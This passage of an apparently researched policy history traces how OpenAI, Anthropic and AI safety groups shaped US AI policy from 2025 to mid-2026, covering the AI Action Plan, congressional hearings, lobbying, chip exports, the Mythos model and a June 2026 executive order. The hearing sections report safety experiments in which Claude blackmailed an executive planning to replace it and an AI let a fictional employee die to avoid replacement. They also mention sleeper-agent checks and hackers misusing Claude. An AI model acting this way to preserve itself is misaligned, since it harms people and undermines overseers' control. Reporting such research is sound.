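IAPS and ARI were both more cautious than Anthropic about timing. IAPS wrote that AI "could eventually exceed human capabilities" in many areas relevant to defense and that experts disagreed about when. ARI thought American companies might build AGI within four years. It compounded 4.5-fold annual growth over 4.6 years to calculate that the computing power behind a new model had grown more than 1,000-fold since Trump's first term.

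The think tanks also discussed China. IAPS put Chinese developers only about six months behind and blamed weak export controls. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, gave competition with China and the unusual nature of AGI as two of its three reasons for urgency in *Developing an AI Action Plan*. A White House official could have learned about the stakes of AGI and the race with China without reading any of the labs' comments.

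But much of the safety groups' evidence came from the labs. ARI cited an Anthropic article to support its warning that models would soon be able to design cyberattacks and deadly pathogens. It also cited a letter from OpenAI whistleblowers about the labs' poor security. IAPS told the White House that OpenAI and Anthropic both expected models due later in 2025 to be able to guide novices through biological and chemical attacks. The passages it quoted were milder, with OpenAI writing that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic that its next model might well need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also cited an international scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio. By 2025 the labs and the safety groups were using each other's work as evidence, so officials could not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

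Their requests overlapped considerably, especially Anthropic's and IAPS's. Both wanted controls on the H20, more intelligence gathering on foreign AI, and classified threat information shared with the labs. Anthropic wrote eight days before IAPS, but IAPS had been publishing research on chip controls since at least the spring of 2024, so the overlap doesn't show that one copied the other.

All four wanted the government to keep a center for testing advanced models, although OpenAI would have made it part of a bargain that freed companies from state laws. Only OpenAI asked for this preemption and for freedom to train on copyrighted work, and only Anthropic set a target for new electric power. ARI alone asked for two measures that would have imposed duties on the labs: protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and a rule that labs with government contracts must prove their models won't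 help build weapons of mass destruction.

### What the White House adopted

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on July 23. The policy database AGORA archived every recommended action as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which makes it possible to compare the plan with the requests line by line:

| Request | Who made it | In the July plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI | Agencies weigh a state's AI rules when awarding some funds | Altered |
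| Test frontier models | All four | A Commerce Department center, CAISI, tests them in partnership with developers | Adopted, with no duty on companies |
| Control the H20 | Anthropic, IAPS | Not mentioned | Ignored |
| Lower the 1,700-chip exemption | Anthropic | Not mentioned | Ignored |
| Enforce chip controls better | Anthropic, IAPS | Work with intelligence agencies, more monitoring abroad, location checks on chips | Adopted |
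| Keep sorting countries into tiers | OpenAI, IAPS, ARI | Packages of American AI for any country that joins an alliance | Altered |
| Allow training on copyrighted work | OpenAI | Not mentioned | Ignored |
| Speed up permits | OpenAI, Anthropic, ARI | New exemptions from environmental review; federal land for data centers | Already policy, extended |
| Add 50 gigawatts by 2027 | Anthropic | No target | Ignored |
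| Use more AI in government | OpenAI, Anthropic | Access for every federal employee whose work could benefit | Already policy, extended |
| Help labs resist spies and hackers | All four | Defense and intelligence agencies work with leading developers | Adopted, without Anthropic's classified channels |
| Gather intelligence on foreign AI | Anthropic, IAPS | Make it a priority and share it among agencies | Adopted |
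| Track AI's effect on the economy | Anthropic | Study jobs and wages using existing surveys; create a research hub | Adopted in part |
| Protect AI whistleblowers | ARI | Not mentioned | Ignored |

CAISI was the AI Safety Institute under a new name. The administration had also announced in May that it would rescind the diffusion rule, which made proposals to change the rule's 1,700-chip exemption and three tiers moot.

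The plan could not give OpenAI full preemption of state AI laws because, as Lehane noted, that takes an act of Congress. The administration instead used federal funding to influence state AI rules, while promising not to interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws". CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* compared the funding provision with a ban on state AI rules that had just failed in Congress. The think tank AEI thought conservatives might object to Washington steering the states this way, and called the plan's omission of copyright odd given the number of lawsuits.

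Five requests in the table came from only one of the labs and from neither safety group. The White House adopted one of them in part, altered one and ignored three. It was much more receptive to the shared requests, ignoring only the one for controls on the H20. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if officials were choosing widely held ideas that suited their existing agenda, and it would be surprising if either lab had written the plan. The labs may still have helped to make some of those ideas widely held.

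Some items in the plan match an advocate's request more closely than a lab's. IAPS asked for a study of ways to verify the location of chips, and ARI asked for stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could be used to make a pathogen. The plan includes both. Neither lab asked for the screening, and OpenAI asked only in general terms for security features built into hardware. But the government already had a framework for screening DNA orders, so the idea didn't originate with ARI.

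The plan does not mention AGI. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) welcomed the omission, calling the term arbitrary and irrelevant to the questions that should guide policy. AEI's *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* warned that the country would be unprepared for machines that could outthink their makers. In Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute said the White House had missed an opportunity to discuss losing control of AI.

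The AI Action Plan still took some of the same concerns seriously. It said that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks involving cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and that experts often could not explain why a model produced a particular answer. It recommended research on controlling AI. The White House presented the race with China as a contest to build "the largest AI ecosystem" rather than AGI, and expected the winner to set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. It also promised that AI would complement American workers rather than replace them. This position is much closer to OpenAI's argument about market share than to Anthropic's description of powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

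### How much credit Anthropic could claim

On the day the plan came out, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's March submission. The two documents do agree on testing, permits, government use of AI, foreign intelligence and the need to watch AI's effect on jobs, but this agreement alone doesn't show that the submission influenced the plan.

Anthropic overstated the resemblance between its submission and the White House's plan in at least one case. It listed the White House's decision to ask the public which federal regulations hold back AI among the proposals "closely aligned" with its own priorities and recommendations, but its March request was narrower, covering only barriers to AI inside federal agencies. The details that would most easily reveal copying also differ. Anthropic wanted new questions in the American Time Use Survey and the Annual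 Business Survey, while the White House chose to use data that agencies already collected and gave a different survey as its example.

If "reflect" means that Anthropic caused the recommendations, the evidence is weak. The administration was already speeding up permits and government adoption, and others had asked for many of the same things. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, called the public's comments "essential" in a post also titled *America's AI Action Plan*. That is some evidence that the drafters used them, but he was thanking thousands of people and groups at once. OpenAI and IAPS had told the government that it could reuse their text without attribution, so the plan's lack of credits doesn't show where its ideas came from.

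Anthropic openly objected that the administration had just reversed its restrictions on selling the H20 chip to China. It also regretted that the plan did not require labs to publish their safety tests, and it still opposed a ban on state AI laws if Washington failed to act. The H20 decision is the best test of whether Anthropic's case about AGI had changed minds. Anthropic had specifically asked for that control, arguing on technical grounds that the chip would help China develop powerful AI, and the administration decided against it.

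### Anthropic's forecast in December 2026

Anthropic's forecast has held up well so far. As the period Anthropic named begins, AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, and agents routinely use ordinary computer programs and can finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Those are large advances on three of the four abilities in Anthropic's definition. It is less clear whether any system matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, since excellence in mathematics and programming doesn't guarantee excellence in biology, where progress often depends on slow experiments. AI also remains less capable of controlling laboratories and robots than of working on a screen.

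Anthropic's March 2025 submission gave officials a useful warning and defined powerful AI clearly enough for them to check whether it had arrived. OpenAI said AGI was approaching but gave no date or test. Anthropic's prediction of late 2026 or 2027 was only the earliest likely date, so it could still be right if powerful AI took another year. Anthropic also made a firmer claim, that powerful AI will be built during the second Trump administration, which ends in January 2029.

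## May to December 2025: Hearings, lobbying money and what Washington decided

Between May and December 2025, Altman and two Anthropic executives testified to Congress that the kind of AI their companies were trying to build would arrive before Trump left office. Over the same months, Congress and the White House were deciding whether states could regulate AI and whether Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China. The labs had asked for specific outcomes on both questions in their March submissions, so those decisions are a better test of their influence than their reception at the hearings.

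### Altman returns to the Senate

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, alongside Microsoft's president and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the data center company CoreWeave. No safety advocate was on the panel. Ted Cruz, who had invited Greg Brockman to the Senate in 2016, again chaired and again raised China before any witness spoke. He said that America had to beat China in AI and should regulate AI as lightly as it had regulated the early internet, according to the committee's transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

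Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, called AGI a "weakly defined term" but wrote that OpenAI was "now confident" of reaching it during Trump's time in office. He had reportedly told Trump the same by phone in January, but this time it was in an official record. He also predicted agents that could do sophisticated software engineering in 2025, perhaps a wave of AI-assisted scientific breakthroughs in 2026, and perhaps useful robots in 2027. One paragraph of his written statement said that AGI had to be safe and described OpenAI's testing, so Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, went a little too far in reporting an absence of references to AI safety in his testimony. However, Altman did not ask Congress for anything on the subject.

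Sam Altman and Brad Smith of Microsoft made arguments about competition with China that senators could accept without believing that AGI was near. When Cruz asked each witness whether America or China was winning, Altman said American models were the best in the world but the lead was "not a huge amount of time". He wanted infrastructure and "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" to keep that lead. Smith said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Andy Kim of New Jersey asked Altman if that was the right way to see the race, and Altman said he wanted the whole world to use American technology, from the chips to services like ChatGPT.

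Altman's answers on regulation were a long way from those he had given two years earlier:

| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Licenses for the most powerful models | A heavy-handed approval process would be "disastrous" |
| Safety standards | A new agency enforces them | Industry works them out first; government may adopt them later |
| Outside testing | Required independent audits | Valuable as part of a voluntary process |
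| When AGI might arrive | Possibly a long way off | By January 2029 |

Maria Cantwell of Washington asked whether the country needed NIST, the federal standards agency, to set AI standards. Three of the four witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful."

Brian Schatz of Hawaii then asked whether the industry could regulate itself. Altman said no, because some policy was good, but explained that he had changed his mind because experience had left him "more afraid that it could go too far". His main example was Europe, where OpenAI often had to launch new features late. Such delays do hurt customers, but they have little to do with the licenses he had proposed, which were meant for future systems with dangerous abilities. He could fairly say that Cruz had asked about European-style regulation in general, not his own narrower plan. But if AGI was less than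 four years away, the models he had wanted to license were much closer than in 2023, and he did not explain why the case for licensing them had become weaker.

The idea Altman was giving up no longer had much support among the senators he was addressing. Republicans now ran the Senate, and Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) reported that the mood there had shifted toward "scant, if any, regulation". Schatz said that nobody on the Democratic side was proposing European-style approval either.

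The senators mostly asked about electricity, exports, children and state laws. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania came closest to asking about superintelligence when he raised "the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that people can no longer predict what follows. Altman replied that AI tools would start helping to create their successors, which some people called the singularity or the takeoff. He said this required "humility and some caution". Fetterman compared the witnesses to Thomas Edison and did not pursue the subject.

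Senator Gary Peters of Michigan said that Altman had told him in his office the year before that AI could eliminate upwards of 70 percent of jobs, and had acknowledged that this might disrupt society. Altman's written statement did not include that figure. Asked about it in public, Altman said that nobody knew exactly how fast the change would come. Jacky Rosen of Nevada and Ted Budd of North Carolina also mentioned recent conversations with him. If Peters remembered correctly, Altman was giving senators a starker account in their offices than he gave at the hearing.

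### Clark and the House committee on China

Seven weeks later, on June 25, Jack Clark of Anthropic testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. His two main points in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) were that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI and that winning was "necessary but not sufficient", because the technology also had to be safe. He wrote that powerful AI "could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027. He was firmer under questioning, telling Darin LaHood of Illinois that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026, according to the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

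Clark asked for tighter chip controls, more federal testing of models, and faster use of AI in government, especially by intelligence agencies. He supported the first request with Anthropic's own tests of DeepSeek's R1. The latest version of R1 refused to answer four of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. Anthropic also measured how much each model could speed up the training of another AI model. R1 achieved a median speedup of 8.5 percent, compared with 200 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 400 percent for an experienced engineer.

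The results support Clark's claims that DeepSeek had weaker safeguards and was behind. They also show that an American model was much closer to doing AI research by itself, which several members regarded as one of the greatest dangers. Clark told them about an experiment in which Claude, given access to a fictional company's emails, sometimes tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. He said models from every major lab behaved similarly when tested, and concluded, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." But the experiment shows only that American companies could find the problem and were willing to publish it. Clark also told Neal Dunn of Florida that a team might need a month to check a single model for hidden "sleeper agent" behavior. He meant this as a warning about Chinese models, but American models pose the same difficulty.

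Ro Khanna of California asked whether outsiders should have to verify the safety of high-risk systems. Clark said it was too early to decide, because government and industry first had to agree on tests, ideally within a year. In 2023 Dario Amodei had asked the Senate to make such tests mandatory. Anthropic, like OpenAI, had become more cautious about binding rules as its forecast date approached, though its position had changed much less than OpenAI's.

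### How members spoke about AGI

Mazie Hirono seems to have been the only senator to use the term AGI at Altman's hearing in May 2023. At Clark's hearing, members repeatedly brought up AGI or superintelligence, and some went further than he did.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said he was working on a bill to require AGI to obey the law and share human values, and claimed that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". Many specialists on China disputed that claim, and he offered no evidence for it. Ritchie Torres of New York said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, and wanted the United States to pursue AI with "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project". Clark told him the comparison was partly wrong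 because private companies had created frontier AI, but did not dispute that there was a race.

Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of an advanced system. Nathaniel Moran of Texas worried about AI that could do its own research, and asked where the "red line" for China was. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

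Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called it the most "AGI-serious" discussion Congress had ever held, according to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. As a safety advocate, he had reason to welcome the change, but the transcript supports his description.

Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, made most of the argument about superintelligence, and the members' ideas about it may have come from him. Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the committee that there were two races. One was an ordinary contest with China for commercial and military advantage. The other was toward superintelligence, and he described it as "humanity against time" because whoever built such a system might lose control of it. He urged Congress to set up classified tests for loss of control and to consider a narrow dialogue with China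 if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. Tokuda addressed her question about losing control to him.

But most of the evidence that alarmed members came from Anthropic. Dunn asked about the blackmail experiment, which he had read about in Clark's newsletter. Krishnamoorthi described another test, in which an AI let a fictional employee die to avoid being replaced, and recalled an earlier meeting where Clark talked about showing his diary to Claude. Neither Anthropic nor the advocate was solely responsible for what the members believed by the end of the morning. Krishnamoorthi had prepared his film clip before Clark or the advocate spoke.

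Ashley Hinson of Iowa pointed out that several senior people at Anthropic had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy or in the Biden administration, and asked how the company managed conflicts of interest. Clark did not explain how, but said that Anthropic had "a simple goal", to win the race and make reliable technology, and that it hired people from many backgrounds.

### Chhabra's case against selling chips to China

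Anthropic's next witness, its head of national security Tarun Chhabra, was an example of what Hinson meant. He had run technology policy on Biden's National Security Council staff, where he helped develop the chip controls of October 2022. Before that he was a fellow at CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded. He testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on December 2.

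In *Statement for the Record*, Chhabra (2025) did not mention his time in the White House, but he criticized the administration he had worked for. He wrote that it had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend America's lead, and that its agreements with allies had left China time to stockpile equipment. He may have reached this view from experience, but it was also useful to share with Republicans who suspected Anthropic of being close to Biden. Chhabra had argued for chip controls inside the government before he argued for them to senators on Anthropic's behalf, which makes it harder to say whether the lab was teaching the government about them or the reverse.

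Chhabra began by arguing that an AI developer needs energy, talent and computing power. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and trained far more scientists and engineers. It was well behind only in computing power. He wrote that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. By these rough figures, the American-designed chips would have about 400 times the total computing power of China's own output. He concluded that access to chips, and to the machines that make them, was the most important factor Washington could control.

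He therefore asked the administration not to approve the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind the best, or anything like it. Selling such chips to China, he wrote, would come to look like "strategic folly" on the scale of admitting the country to the World Trade Organization. He also wanted Congress to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips through the cloud or using frontier American models. Anthropic had already barred businesses majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operated, and Chhabra said this had put national security ahead of near-term profit.

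Chhabra's most vivid evidence did not support his main request, a ban on selling chips to China. In September 2025, Anthropic had caught hackers whom it linked to the Chinese state using Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. This was a strong warning about what AI could do for spies, but a chip ban would not have stopped the hackers, because they were using an American model.

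### Lobbying and campaign money

Both labs were spending much more on Washington by then. Their filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act show how small they had been in 2023, and how small they still were beside Meta:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | About $3.1 million |
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | About $26.3 million |

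Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, about twice its combined total for 2023 and 2024. No AI safety group reported spending anywhere near as much as Meta. The two labs got their hearings with Congress and the White House in 2023 despite tiny lobbying budgets, further evidence that their products and their leaders' fame gained them access.

Campaign money soon far exceeded the labs' spending on lobbying. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other technology investors launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favor light federal regulation and oppose a patchwork of state laws. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million that year, and another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. They gave as individuals, not on OpenAI's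 behalf. Meta set up its own committees for state elections.

On the other side, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want AI safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm, Public First Action. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the safety groups that had commented on the AI Action Plan. A major donor to the safety movement had helped fund Anthropic's start in 2021, and Anthropic's donation to a campaign led by a safety advocate made it even harder to treat the company and the movement as independent of each other.

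This money came too late to have influenced most of what Washington decided in 2025. Leading the Future did not exist when the Senate voted on state AI laws in July, and Anthropic made its gift after the year's decisions on chips.

### Who won the fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version instead pressured states through federal broadband money. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

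OpenAI and Anthropic had taken different sides, though both ultimately wanted a federal standard. Altman told Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming in May that complying with 50 sets of rules would be "quite bad" and would slow OpenAI down. In June, Amodei wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument". Clark told Seth Moulton of Massachusetts that Congress should keep state action available until it passed its own law, because very little time remained. Moulton said he hoped this would inform his colleagues' votes that week.

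The labs' forecasts favored Anthropic's side of this argument. A ten-year moratorium would have lasted until 2035, at least six years after the latest date Altman had given for AGI. If Congress had not acted in that time, nobody could have enforced state laws written for the most powerful systems ever built.

There is little sign, however, that this reasoning decided the vote. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove the moratorium, wanted states to be able to protect children, musicians and conservatives from technology companies until Congress did. Republican governors and most state attorneys general had also objected. The margin overstates the opposition, since even Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. Anthropic and the safety groups were part of a much larger winning coalition whose members mostly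 had other concerns.

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn and failed to get it into the annual defense bill. On December 11, Trump gave them part of what they wanted in an executive order. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also directed White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws except on some subjects, including child safety.

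OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz gained the most from the order, since they had all sought relief from state rules. Their gain was limited because a president can't cancel a state law by order, and California had already enacted a law in September, with Anthropic's support, that required frontier developers to publish their safety plans. Cruz and much of the industry had opposed state regulation for ordinary commercial reasons, which are enough to explain the order without OpenAI's case about AGI.

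### Nvidia beats Anthropic on chips

Anthropic's position on Nvidia's H20 chip prevailed for about three months. In March, Anthropic asked the government to control exports of the chip, and in April the administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell it to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump in July, and within days the company announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

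The H200 decision was a clearer defeat. On December 8, six days after Chhabra asked senators to resist it, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved customers in China if the government received 25 percent. The H200 has about six times the processing power of the H20. Nvidia had also helped block a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, keeping it out of that year's defense legislation even though Microsoft as well as Anthropic supported it. Nvidia had spent less on lobbying than either lab in 2024, so its influence did not come from many years of outspending them. Huang had direct access to Trump, an argument about American jobs and exports, and a way for the government to share the revenue.

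Trump still did not allow Nvidia to sell China its best chips, the Blackwell line. Chhabra had praised him for that restriction.

The administration also treated AI as strategic. In its AI Action Plan, it had promised to win the race, partly by exporting American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology so that they would not build a replacement. Chhabra replied in his statement that China wanted other countries to depend on its technology but would not accept depending on theirs. The two sides disagreed over whether chip sales would prolong China's dependence or help it catch up, and either view is compatible with believing that AI matters enormously.

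Restricting chip sales to China matters more if AGI is close. Suppose China would need five years to replace American chips. If powerful AI is two years away, selling chips now helps China throughout those two years, and the benefit of keeping it dependent comes too late. If powerful AI is twenty years away, delaying China's chip industry could be worth more than the advantage China gains from the sales. By approving H200 sales, the administration acted as though it did not believe Anthropic's forecast of when powerful AI would arrive, or gave other goals more weight.

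David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, openly disbelieved the warnings about AGI. In August 2025 he wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because AI had not begun the rapid takeoff to AGI that they predicted. In October he accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would favor it. Sacks had heard the lab's case about AGI and associated it with the safety movement, so Anthropic's ties to safety advocates may have made its warnings less persuasive to him.

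After Nvidia won the July decision in Washington, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia sold very few that autumn. This supports Chhabra's view that Beijing did not intend to stay dependent on American chips. But a government that believed AGI was two years away, and that computing power would decide who got there, would have had good reason to buy every chip it could.

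## 2026: Private briefings, dangerous models and calls for binding rules

Through 2025, the labs mostly asked officials to act on forecasts. In April 2026, Anthropic told them about a model that could already break into the software that banks, hospitals and governments rely on. Within days, people who had ignored the company's warnings about AGI took this warning seriously. By the end of June, the Trump administration had set up voluntary tests of advanced models, used export law against two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another model.

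### Who was briefed on Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to the model so they could repair important software before other developers had similar models.

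The company also wrote that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with American officials about what the model could do in attack and defense. An Anthropic official quoted in the Miami Herald said the company had briefed senior people across the government before the announcement. They included staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. According to The Daily Beast, officials had known about the model since February.

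Two weeks after Mythos was announced, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, the country's main civilian cyber defense agency, still had no access to it, although some other parts of the government did. CISA therefore had to rely largely on other people's accounts of the model.

The warning quickly reached the top of the government. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke by phone to the heads of leading technology companies about a week before the announcement, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. The Wall Street Journal article *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes what was probably the same call, with Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk among the participants. Vance told them that the new models could disrupt small-town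 banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments weren't equipped to cope. A White House briefing had helped to alarm him. The reporters don't say who supplied the evidence for that briefing, but Anthropic is an obvious possibility.

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks were protecting themselves against Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

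Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. On March 2, Bessent announced that the Treasury would stop using Anthropic's products, according to CryptoSlate's *Fed, Treasury warn banks that Anthropic-class AI now poses a systemic cyber risk*. Yet on April 17 he joined Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to meet Amodei. AFP's *White House hosts 'productive' visit with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive".

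Amodei's meeting is one of the clearest cases of independent access in the record. No safety advocate appears in these accounts as a go-between. He got the meeting while his company was fighting the government in court, apparently because officials needed to understand what it had built.

### What government testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly Rishi Sunak's AI Safety Institute, ran its own tests of Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* first reports results from exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at these.

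A harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network. The testers estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

The AI Security Institute later reported that a newer version of Mythos finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show how much the model had improved on the first simulation. A model with a constant 45 percent chance of success would finish three times or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six times or more in another quarter. But finishing the second simulation at all was new. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the first simulation in three of ten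 attempts, so officials had evidence that the danger was neither limited to one company nor just its publicity.

The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The testers therefore said they could not be sure that Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. They reached narrower conclusions than Anthropic, but did so without relying on the company's judgment.

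### From alarm to an executive order

The Trump administration responded slowly, and its officials disagreed with one another. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that the White House put Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in charge, and that Bessent complained he wasn't moving quickly enough. Officials opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from roughly 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. David Sacks, who had dismissed warnings about AGI the year before, remained unconvinced. "People are treating this like some existential threat," he said on his podcast. "I don't think it is." He thought companies could manage the problem by using the same tools to fix their security.

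The labs had a say in the response from early on. In late April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Sources at the companies said the labs were cooperating, and Axios wrote that the labs had an interest in avoiding something more drastic. In early May, the Commerce Department signed new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's xAI.

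Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 but dropped the plan. Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly called him to object (Fortune, 2026). Trump said he worried that the order would weaken America's lead over China. An earlier draft had given the government up to 90 days to examine a model before release, but the order he signed on June 2 allowed only 30 (NPR, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, Michigan Public, 2026). Altman and Amodei had both helped to popularize the argument about racing China, which had now become a reason to weaken a policy inspired by one of their companies' models.

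The text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The system works in three steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberspace. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models are "covered".
2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
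3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that the people who run critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses first.

Developers can decline to take part, and by its own terms this part of the order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. A model falls under the system only because of its cyber abilities. The order doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control, the dangers Amodei had described to the Senate in 2023, and it doesn't mention AGI. Trump was responding to what Mythos could do, and the order is weak evidence that he had accepted the labs' larger forecasts.

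### Altman and Amodei ask for different rules

Altman was in Washington on June 3, the day after Trump signed the order. He had come to argue against any requirement that the government approve models before release and to ask for more money for the Commerce Department's tests, according to *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (Rozen, 2026). He was scheduled to meet the House speaker, Mike Johnson, who had co-hosted the Capitol dinner for him in 2023.

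OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework built on the safety laws that states had begun to pass, with CAISI as the government's main institution for AI safety. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted that this was a mild disagreement with Trump, who had given the central role to the NSA. It was also a change for OpenAI, since Altman had told senators in 2025 that the country did not need the federal standards agency to set AI standards, and the company now wanted to expand CAISI, a center inside that agency.

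Amodei went much further on June 10 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic had therefore supported laws, such as California's, that made developers disclose their safety procedures. Amodei now thought that the risks were "clearly here" and that the most powerful models should have to pass technical tests, much as an airliner needs a regulator's approval before it carries passengers.

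| | Trump's order, June 2 | OpenAI, June 3 | Anthropic, June 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | NSA and other agencies | CAISI, a civilian center | A government agency, or private evaluators that it authorizes |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and other threats to national security | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the others |
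| Power to block a release | No | No | Yes, for those four risks |

Amodei wrote that Mythos "proves beyond doubt" that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and serious risks from autonomous AI perhaps not long after. He repeated his main forecast that another year or two of progress at the same rate would probably produce powerful AI.

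Mythos is good evidence for the first of these claims but much weaker evidence for the rest. A model can find a software flaw and test its attack on a computer within minutes, whereas making a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Still, officials who had seen one of Anthropic's warnings come true had some reason to listen to the others.

Both men had interests at stake. Anthropic had filed confidentially on June 1 to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was preparing to do the same. Rozen pointed out that federal requirements could reduce the industry's profits if they slowed releases. Altman's position therefore served his company more obviously, though demanding test requirements could also help a company that already ran many such tests. Anthropic, whose lobbying budget had already grown quickly, promised "substantial financial backing" for its proposals.

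### The government restricts releases anyway

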